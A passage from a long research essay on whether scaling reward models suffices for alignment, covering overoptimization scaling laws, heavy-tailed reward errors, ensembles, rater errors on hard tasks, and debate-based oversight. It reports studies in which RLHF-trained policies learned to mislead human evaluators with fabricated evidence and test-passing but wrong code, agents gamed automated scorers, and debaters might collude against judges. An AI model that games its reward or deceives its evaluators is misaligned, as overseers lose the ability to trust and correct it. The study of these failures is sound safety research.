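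In reinforcement learning, the peak is even more sensitive to $\beta$. It is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. If $\alpha=1$, halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from $d\approx2.7$ to $d\approx20$ and raises the gain from about 1.4 to 5. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same effect, so KL divergence alone is not a sound basis for comparing the two methods.

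Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$, which is an unusually good test.

### What more parameters and data change

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, larger proxies had smaller $\beta$ under both methods. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant, so larger proxies did better almost entirely because they withstood more optimization. This is the best evidence that scaling reduces exploitation. WorldPM's improvement on adversarial tests also suggests this, although those tests used fixed responses rather than responses from a policy optimized to exploit the model's errors.

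Gao and colleagues describe the trend in $\beta$ as approximately logarithmic, which can't continue indefinitely. Suppose $\beta$ falls by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in reward model size, from 0.35 at 3 million parameters to 0.20 at 3 billion. It would reach zero at 30 trillion parameters and then turn negative, which would mean that each further step of optimization helps more than the last. A curve that flattens out at 0.10 can match the four values between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to within about 0.016. With $\alpha=1$, no reward model of any size on that curve could support a best-of-N gain above 2.5. A floor in $\beta$ would therefore matter as much for the optimization claim as an error floor does for the label claim.

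More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same 2,000 did not. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons to reach this threshold but improved faster beyond it. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss are equally robust, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss.

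The policy's size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level. But the two policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same for both. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou et al., 2024) also reports that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model. If more capable policies don't exploit a reward model more, that removes a major worry, but comparing two policies, one five times the size of the other, can't establish this.

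The experiment's design probably makes scaling look better than it is. The gold reward comes from a 6-billion-parameter network with the same architecture as the proxies, so as the proxies approach that size, they can in principle reproduce it exactly. Human judgment may be harder for a network to represent. Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiment leaves out labeling mistakes, such as those raters make when a good-looking answer misleads them. If the gold model shared those mistakes, its reward would keep rising while the responses got worse.

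### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on data. The theory of Aouad and colleagues partly fills this gap. It combines the limit that $M$ comparisons place on the gain with a limit from the policy's divergence $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

As before, $\sigma$ is the spread in the worth of responses and $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, ignoring constants.

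The limit from divergence holds because raising the average of a normal distribution by $g$ requires a divergence of at least $g^2/2\sigma^2$, so a divergence of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the bound. Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to it by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, ranking the responses by how often they win, and choosing a highly ranked one that suits the prompt. For large $M$ and $K$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound.

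This gives a rule for how hard to optimize. If $p$ is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3, which for best-of-N corresponds to about 550 samples per prompt. A million comparisons support a divergence of about 9.9, or about 54,000 samples per prompt. So a hundred times as much data justifies choosing from roughly a hundred times as many responses.

However, the gain grows slowly with more data. In the idealized bound, doubling a data-limited gain requires quadrupling $\log M$, which means raising the number of comparisons, $M$, to about its fourth power. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about $10^{16}$.

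The experiments don't confirm anything that precise. Each training prompt supplied 300 pairs, and Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so their results also reflect the benefit of more varied prompts. For each reward model they recorded the highest gold reward at any $N$ up to 8,192, averaged over 128 new prompts. Developers have no gold reward to locate that peak with. The experiments also replaced reinforcement learning with a calculation that gives more weight to high-scoring samples, so they trained no policy that could learn to exploit the reward model.

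They fitted $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the results, and the fourth-power rule holds only when the intercept $a$ is zero. With $a=-1$ and $b=0.8$, for example, doubling the gain from 10,000 comparisons takes about 12 billion comparisons instead of $10^{16}$. In all four settings with the smallest reward model, they couldn't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fit slightly better. The choice of curve has only a modest effect on predictions, because if the two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithmic one predicts only about 14% more improvement by 300 million.

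Overoptimization also cannot occur in their theory, because it assumes an ideal reward model whose score equals the expected worth of a response given all the comparisons. When a policy maximizes that score, its responses are, on average, worth as much as their scores. Overoptimization therefore comes from scores that are higher than the evidence justifies.

### Rare errors with very high scores

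Gao and colleagues divide overoptimization into two main parts. The first is noise in the scores, which wastes some of the optimization from the start and lowers $\alpha$. The second appears when the policy moves beyond the responses the reward model was trained on, and they think it accounts for most of $\beta$. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold reward would never fall as the proxy reward rose. They did observe a fall, so the noise must not be independent, not be normal, or not be the only problem.

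Reward model errors may have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the starting policy has a $T^{-2}$ chance of producing a response that scores above $T$. About one response in a million then scores above 1,000. If training produces a policy that gives such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08. If the high scores are all error, users gain nothing. If the policy instead gives responses that score above a million once in every 1,000 answers, the average rises by at least 1,000 with a divergence of only about 0.02.

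Light-tailed scores are much harder to exploit this way. If the chance of a score above $T$ is $e^{-T}$, raising the average by 10 takes a divergence of at least 7.6, which a KL penalty would discourage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso named the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart in a 2024 paper. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so catastrophic Goodhart seems to be a risk to watch for, not a known defect of current reward models. If larger models turned out to have heavier tails, their average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

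Developers could cap the scores to keep a rare response from dominating the average, but the exploit would still tie with the best honest answers for the top score. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't explain every decline. Under very strong selection, they bring the gain back to zero, because the selected response is no better than a random one. The gain falls below zero only if the overrated responses are worse than average.

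Another approach starts from the correlation between the reward model's scores and true worth. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as optimizing a score that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy but stops doing so under optimization. A short calculation shows how much such a correlation guarantees. Measure both quantities in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be their correlation and $g$ the gain in the proxy score. Then

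$$\text{true gain} \ge \rho g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(\chi^2-g^2)},$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the policy has moved, the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ over the starting policy's responses.

If a reward model's scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with true reward, picking the best of 16 responses guarantees a true gain of at least 0.7 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at just under 60 responses, and beyond that the correlation alone doesn't rule out a loss. Most reward models will do better than this worst case. But quite moderate optimization can still do harm when the correlation on ordinary responses is strong, so developers need other evidence that the model's errors aren't of the worst kind.

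Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing $\chi^2$ divergence instead of KL divergence. This could help in the heavy-tailed example, because raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.08 but a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 100.

Agents that act over long periods may face a more serious version of the problem. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *Consequentialist objectives and catastrophe*, in which an agent selects from a large space of outcomes and performs catastrophically with high probability. A chatbot choosing among a few thousand replies has far fewer chances to pick a disastrous one that scores well. The result therefore matters most for reward models that score the effects of an agent's actions, about which there is much less evidence. The 2026 reports of agents gaming automated scorers show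 that capable agents can find and exploit flaws in a score. But where the scorer was a program instead of a network trained on judgments, the reports don't show how well models of human preference withstand such agents.

### Remedies

The most common remedy is to stop optimizing early, either directly or with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It changed how far the policy moved but didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early avoids the decline in gold reward but doesn't raise its peak, and finding that peak requires new judgments from outside the reward model.

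Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores. If each model's error has variance $v$ and any two models' errors have correlation $c$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. Averaging reduces independent errors but leaves shared ones, such as the low scores that both models in Christian and colleagues' comparison gave to some words for minority groups. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

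Pessimism lowers a response's score in proportion to its uncertainty, which can be estimated from disagreement within an ensemble or in some other way. Say one response scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and another scores 2.6 with an uncertainty of 1.0. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 1.8 and 1.6, so the first response ranks higher. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on ordinary fitted scores can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, if the data cover the relevant responses well enough. In practice, the uncertainty estimates have to be good where the reward model is weak, but LeVine and colleagues found that their small model was most overconfident on slightly unfamiliar text.

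Collecting fresh labels during training seems the most promising remedy, because it corrects the reward model on the responses that the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues work out the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain increases by

$$\beta d\log k.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single run to $d=5$ ends with a gain of about 1, well past its peak, while five rounds of distance 1 give a gain of 5. This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. It also breaks down for very short rounds, because the predicted total gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. Noise lowers $\alpha$, and fresh labels don't reverse that loss.

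A constant $\beta$ means every new reward model is as easy to exploit as the last. The total gain can still grow as long as each round stops early enough. So finding new exploits after every round of labels would not by itself refute the sufficiency claim. It would mean that developers must keep collecting labels for as long as they keep optimizing, and that the raters must be able to recognize each new exploit.

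Adversarial training, which Juneja and colleagues used for mathematics, tries to find exploits in the reward model before the policy does. But a wrong step in a proof is easier to label than a subtly manipulative answer, and the method protects only against exploits the adversary can find. Gao and colleagues expect that their scaling laws may break down once policies can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models in their experiments could not do.

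All of these remedies still count as current reward modeling, so a test of the sufficiency claim should include them.

### The trend that would refute the sufficiency claim

An eventual decline in response quality under optimization isn't enough to refute the claim. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, quality peaks for every proxy, and a developer can stop optimizing there if the policy is good enough. The relevant evidence is how the peak moves as the reward model and the policy both grow. Most experiments enlarge only the reward model, so they don't test it with the stronger policies that future reward models will be used to train.

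A decisive experiment would pair reward models with policies of the same size, for example 8, 70 and 600 billion parameters, from at least two model families. Experts with enough time and information would supply the training labels and judge the policy at regular checkpoints. Each run would use the same reinforcement learning algorithm, with fresh labels and pessimism about uncertain rewards, and continue well past the point where the experts' ratings peak. The experimenters would also run each reward model with a policy of a different size, to find out whether the reward model's size or the policy's size moves the peak.

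The experimenters need about 3,800 comparisons at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate against the starting policy from 70% to 67%. Judging all the checkpoints still takes far fewer comparisons than training a large reward model. The experimenters should also inspect the reward model's highest-scoring responses separately, since an average can keep rising while a few responses in 10,000 become dangerous.

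Suppose the gain peaks at a divergence of about 50 for all three sizes, but developers need to train to 150 for the policy to do the work they want. If more labels and larger reward models no longer move the peak, and the reward model gives high scores to responses that experts reject, that would be strong evidence against the optimization claim and therefore against sufficiency. The evidence would be even stronger if the peak came earlier as the policy and reward model grew, because policies would be learning to exploit reward models faster than reward models improve. The strongest support this kind of experiment could give for the claim would be the opposite trend, with $\beta$ still falling in the largest models and the peak moving beyond the divergence to which developers train.

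## Whether errors grow as tasks get harder to judge

Fresh labels can repair an exploited reward model only if raters recognize the exploit. Most people can spot filler in an answer, but far fewer can spot a false step on the fourth page of a proof. If raters make more mistakes on harder tasks, a reward model trained on their choices could be reliable on everyday requests but unreliable on the work people most need a capable system for.

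### A test graded by difficulty

The experimenter first sorts tasks into grades of difficulty. Suitable measures of difficulty are the time an expert needs, the published level of a competition problem, or how often a fixed group of solvers succeeds. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use the success rates of 15 language models, with 64 attempts per problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Disagreement among raters is a bad measure, because raters may agree on exactly the tasks they all misjudge. The errors of the reward model under test are also a bad measure, because the hardest grade would then consist of whatever that model gets wrong.

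At each grade, the experimenter then measures how often

- two raters agree with each other;
- a rater agrees with a verified answer, or with a panel of experts who had enough time and tools;
- the reward model agrees with that same standard.

Agreement between raters can rise while the raters get worse, so it is not a reliable substitute for the other two. Suppose every pair contains one right and one wrong response. Each rater picks the right one 96% of the time on easy tasks and 70% of the time on medium tasks. On hard tasks, raters can't check the responses, so 90% of them pick the more polished one, which is right in only 30% of pairs. Suppose also that a small reward model predicts the majority's choice on 80% of pairs at every difficulty level, and a large one predicts it on all pairs.

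| Grade | Rater with rater | Rater with verified answer | Small reward model with verified answer | Large reward model with verified answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 96% | 80% | 100% |
| Middling | 58% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Hard | 82% | 34% | 38% | 30% |

Raters agree more on hard tasks than on moderately difficult ones because they all rely on how polished the answers are, so they make the same mistakes. On moderately difficult tasks they make different mistakes, which split the vote. The formula used earlier to estimate a noise ceiling would convert their 82% agreement on hard tasks into 90% accuracy, because it assumes that raters are right more often than wrong.

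If the grades are equally common, the larger reward model raises average accuracy from 66% to 77%. A benchmark that mixed the grades would show an improvement, even though accuracy on hard tasks fell from 38% to 30%.

### Raters who make the same mistakes

Training a policy against a reward model can make the policy's answers harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (This Wen is not the lead author of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They read the policy's argument for one of the answers before deciding. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The table compares both groups' verdicts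 on outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on evaluations of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
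| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and writing slightly more tests on the programming task. The policies had learned to mislead them by fabricating more convincing evidence and writing tangled programs that passed the tests people tend to write. When Wen and colleagues trained on verified correctness instead, the policies improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the fault was in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

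This is good evidence that raters and reward models can share weaknesses that a policy will exploit. It is less informative about scaling because the policies had only 7 billion parameters, the programming reward was a program rather than a learned model, and the researchers did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill. More time for the original raters may not have been enough, though, because the reward model in the second row was based on evaluations by people who had no time limit.

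In the programming task, real evaluators also agreed for the wrong reasons. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been $0.49^2\approx0.24$. Most of their agreement therefore came from something other than correctness, probably the simple tests they all relied on.

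Asking raters how sure they are may not reveal where they make more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove shared mistakes. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to science problems that reach the correct result through a shortcut that skips the analysis the problem was meant to test. On 300 solutions, judges from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26% as shortcuts and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But judges missed shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves, so their agreement on those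 problems is weak evidence that they are right.

Adding more AI judges has limited benefit because their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the error correlation $\rho$ within juries made up of a single model was about 0.66 to 0.71 for one model family and above 0.94 for another. As with ensembles of reward models, shared errors don't average out, so nine judges with $\rho=0.68$ are worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

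### From easy labels to hard tasks

Developers could collect judgments only on tasks that people judge well, and rely on the reward model to generalize to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems with five published difficulty levels. They trained process reward models on problems from levels 1 to 3 and applied them to levels 4 and 5.

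The reward models helped select among solutions. In weighted voting, a policy writes many solutions, and each votes for its final answer with a weight that depends on its reward score. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, this beat an unweighted majority vote by 8–10% on the harder problems. The advantage was larger on the hard problems than on the easy ones. We would see the opposite if the reward models had learned only to recognize good solutions to easy problems.

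Reinforcement learning gave weaker results. In the best runs, the policy's overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, which beat a policy fine-tuned on solutions from all five levels (31.4%). But accuracy on the hard levels rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. Of the 26 newly solved problems in the 500-problem test, 23 were easy and 3 were hard. With one training method, a version of DPO, accuracy on the hard levels was 10.7% when Sun and colleagues added hard problems that only the easy-trained reward model could score, and 16.0% without them. These are single runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, so the difference may partly be noise, but the overall rise to 34.0% doesn't show that training on easy labels made the policy much better at hard problems.

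Selection also transferred to programming. A reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter policy. Its choices solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for the policy's default answers. On 100 competition-level problems, its choices solved three and the default answers solved one.

A policy might not need labels for hard tasks if it already has the knowledge to do them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model often answered hard questions about equally well whether its examples were easy or hard, probably because the examples mostly drew out knowledge from pretraining. Other studies cited in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found an advantage for hard training data. All of these studies measure how well a model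 answers. A reward model could still fail to recognize a good answer that its underlying language model could write.

Transfer can also run out at higher grades. The survey reports that process reward models trained on school and competition problems lose accuracy on problems as hard as those in the AIME. In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues asked ten language models to judge solutions, and all ten were less accurate on an Olympiad benchmark than on an easier one. Here are four of them:

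| Judge | Easier benchmark (MATH500) | Harder benchmark (OlympiadBench) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 59.7% | 57.7% | 2.0 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73.5% | 54.7% | 18.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 70.1% | 18.8 points |
| o3 | 96.5% | 84.5% | 12.0 points |

The smallest judge's accuracy drops the least only because it is poor on both benchmarks. Comparing judges at the same level of difficulty is therefore better than comparing how much each one declines. On the harder benchmark, accuracy rises from about 55% for the Llama model to 85% for o3, so better judges can still do well on harder tasks.

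Zhou and colleagues reach the more pessimistic conclusion that enlarging the judge cannot by itself overcome some basic difficulties of verification. They asked 15 language models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, to accept or reject solutions to problems of known difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, the better a model was at solving problems, the better it judged solutions. On mathematics problems that the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, judging accuracy levelled off at around 65% as solving ability rose, and on hard problems in other subjects it barely improved.

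That seems too strong. The experiment graded problems as hard when the judging models themselves failed to solve them, so it mostly shows that models judge badly on problems they also solve badly. Later models such as o3 might do much better on the same problems. WorldPM's losses on hard objective tests likewise fell consistently only at 72 billion parameters. The experiment's judges were also ordinary language models following instructions, rather than reward models trained on good labels for hard problems.

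Another of their findings is more worrying for reward modeling. Problem difficulty mainly affected how often judges accepted correct solutions, while policy strength determined how often they caught wrong ones. A 72-billion-parameter judge rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy but only 17% of those from a much stronger policy. Strong policies make fewer obvious mistakes, and the mistakes they do make fit together into a coherent argument. So if a reward model and the policy it trains improve at the same rate, the reward model may not catch a larger share of wrong answers. A graded test should use responses from the strongest policy developers plan to train.

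Judges also often tried to solve the problem themselves and compared answers. On the hard problems, 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. One of the assumptions behind Leike and colleagues' optimism is that evaluating work is easier than doing it. This result weakens that assumption, at least for judges that evaluate by redoing the work.

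### Critiques, debate and decomposition

Defenders of reward modeling mainly reply that people can have help judging difficult work. Research on scalable oversight, in which people or models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, has produced several kinds of assistance.

In a critique, an AI system points out possible flaws, and the rater only has to check whether each one is real. This works when a flaw is hard to find but easy to recognize. It fails if the critic misses the same flaws as the rater, or if the critic persuades the rater that a sound answer is wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment with an even simpler method, in which people chatted with an unreliable assistant. They did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working unaided.

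Decomposition breaks a task into parts small enough to judge and then combines the verdicts, but errors can accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts and raters have an independent 98% chance of judging each one correctly, they will judge all 20 correctly only about 67% of the time.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, because the opponent can point to its weakest step and the judge only has to assess that step. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong.

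Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked human judges to choose between true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies. They selected the judges so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. The table gives accuracy before and after assistance.

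| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, unfamiliar technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| People with mainstream views, COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 84.9% → 90.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% → 79.0% | – |

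The benefit for people is encouraging but modest. The percentages in the first row are consistent with 92 judges, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. Other human studies are less favorable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that showing people opposing arguments or guiding their research had no overall advantage over letting them consult the model freely.

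Whether debate keeps working as systems improve matters more here than how much it helps today. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gave each language model two Elo ratings, which measure skill based on wins and losses, one as a judge and one as a debater. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge as debaters, a trend that favors debate. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth neither rating changed much.

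They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. When the strongest system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer, enough to win about 10 of 11 head-to-head comparisons, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in three other oversight games. All of these rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. Even the debate rate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would achieve by guessing in a single two-sided debate. Advanced debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, which they assumed would not happen.

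### Better labels or a new method

Using critics or debaters only to help people produce labels still counts as scaling current reward modeling, as defined here, if the reward model then scores new responses alone.

The case is different when a critic must argue about each new response before it is scored. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this by giving a weaker judge the problem, the stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and according to its title, debate helps. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models through debate. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI system in place of the human raters.) Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with the standard method, but they also cite a 2026 study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. If developers train critics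 to win arguments and need them for every score, it seems best to call the result a new method.

An experiment could test whether reward models need only better labels or also need help when scoring. One group of reward models would learn from the labels of unaided raters, and a second from the labels of raters helped by a critic. Both would score hard-to-judge responses without help. A third group would learn from the same labels as the second but also read a critique before scoring. If the second group matches the third, better labels were enough. If only the third does well, even among the largest networks, reward models also need the critic's help when scoring. That would be evidence that current reward modeling is insufficient, although a close successor might work.

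### The pattern that would count against scaling

Suppose raters with tools, critics and plenty of time reach 90% accuracy on the hardest grade. Suppose also that reward models with 8, 70 and 600 billion parameters, trained on those raters' labels, improve with size on every easier grade but score 62%, 63% and 62% on the hardest, and that more labels from that grade don't help. This would count heavily against the judgment claim, because the labels are good and the networks are large. About 1,500 test pairs per model at that grade would give the experimenter an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65%.

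If the raters reach only 60% even with all the help, the same flat line is much weaker evidence about the network. If no known form of assistance improved the labels, that would still be a problem for the sufficiency claim, but the problem would affect every method that learns from human judgments. A third possibility, shown in the invented table, is that larger reward models agree more with the raters and less with the verified answers, in which case scaling would make the score less accurate on hard tasks.

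Any such experiment needs verified answers at the hardest grade, and sometimes no single expert can provide them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) suggests using specialists who can only rule options out. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may know that it isn't the heart. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, the specialist will rule out its answer a third of the time. If specialists rule out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model is wrong on about 30% of them, even though nobody has supplied a correct answer.

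### Where there is no answer to verify

Suppose a woman's father has dementia and asks for his wife every morning, and the woman wants to know whether to remind him that his wife has died. Some of what she needs to know is factual, though it may be hard to check, such as whether the news distresses him all over again each time and whether he remembers it by noon. Whether he is owed the truth anyway is a question of value, and no one can look up the answer. The graded test works for the factual questions because someone can eventually say which raters were wrong.

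Decomposition separates the two kinds of question but doesn't remove the second. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that breaking up a difficult task can leave parts that still require judgment and on which experts disagree. In its example, researchers must decide how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is secretly scheming. If experts can't settle a question like that, they will probably find it no easier to settle what honesty requires of the daughter.

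An experimenter can still check whether people's moral judgments are stable. Separate panels could hear the best case for each side, in different orders, and judge again a month later. A reward model that predicts their final verdicts has learned something closer to considered judgment than one that predicts their first reactions. But the panels could agree and still be wrong, since a persuasive enough debater could lead them all to the same mistake.

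Another option is to test how reward models handle a shift to new types of questions with verified answers, then use the results to predict how they will handle similar shifts to questions without them. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) built 69 such tests. Reward models based on LLaMA generalized well even to very different tasks, but carefully designed examples showed that they often favored answers resembling ordinary internet text over answers that followed the instruction. Good results on these tests therefore give only limited reassurance about moral questions.

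A reward model that failed the graded test on medicine could still have learned how people weigh honesty against comfort, since weighing them takes no medical training. And one that caught every false step in a proof might have learned nothing about what the daughter owes him.

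## Whether another method does better at equal cost

If the largest reward models stop improving on questions like the daughter's, switching to another method might not help. Two methods that learn from the same divided or mistaken raters will probably level off at about the same accuracy, because the raters limit both. To establish that a new method is needed, researchers would therefore have to show that reward models level off and that an alternative keeps improving beyond that point with the same data, computation and human time.

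### Matching the budgets

The experimenter gives both methods the same tasks and the same starting language model, and repeats the comparison at several budgets. Each budget has to cover everything a method uses, including the hours people spend writing rules or answering questions, any larger model that supplies training examples, and the computing needed to produce each score once the system is running. Both methods should also get the same number of tuning runs.

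Leaving out one cost can reverse the result. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of choosing an answer to a mathematics problem. In the first, a model writes many solutions and the most common answer wins. In the second, a generative reward model checks each solution up to 32 times and picks the one with the best average verdict. With the same number of solutions the reward model did better, and it could match voting with a quarter as many. But a check took about twice as many tokens as a solution. With $S$ solutions and $V$ checks of each, the cost in units of one solution is

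$$C = S(1+2V),$$

so 32 checks make every solution 65 times as expensive. At equal computation, voting won at low budgets. The reward model needed 8 times as much computation to draw level, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. This is a real case of crossing curves, although voting needs a final answer to count, which advice about a parent with dementia doesn't have.

A hypothetical comparison illustrates what a reversal would look like for values. Researchers test a scalar reward model against an alternative, and a panel of experts who trained neither method decides which choices are wrong.

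| Total budget | Reward model's error | Alternative's error |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| $100,000 | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| $1 million | 16.5% | 15.9% |
| $10 million | 14.3% | 10.0% |

If $n$ is the budget in units of $10,000, the reward model's error rate is $0.12+0.18\,n^{-0.3}$ and the alternative's is $0.40\,n^{-0.2}$. The curves cross at about $730,000, so a team that could only afford the budgets in the first two rows would choose the reward model. At $1 million the alternative leads by 0.6 percentage points, but 2,000 test cases are too few to detect this reliably. If exactly one method is right on 15% of cases, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points. At $10 million the alternative's lead is nearly five standard errors.

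A crossing between the two methods' performance curves matters more than the size of the lead at any one budget. An alternative that scored 4 points higher at every budget would be the better choice, but it would not show that scaling reward models had stopped working.

### Reasoning before scoring

The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from DeepSeek. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write principles for each prompt, critique the responses against them, and score each response from 1 to 10. Training rewarded the model for giving its highest score to the response labeled best. Because the model writes different principles each time, developers can sample many judgments and add up the scores. They can also use a second, scalar model to discard the less reliable half before adding. For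 comparison, the team trained a Bradley–Terry model from the same starting network on all the data that model could use.

| Version | RewardBench | RMB | Human preferences | Correctness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| Reasoning, one judgment | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning, 32 judgments with filtering | 90.4 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 72.8 |

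The reasoning model's higher average comes from RewardBench and RMB, two general benchmarks. The scalar model scored higher than every version of the reasoning model on the other two tests, both from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. One of those tests consists of people's actual preferences, so the higher average is weak evidence that the reasoning model learned more about what people want.

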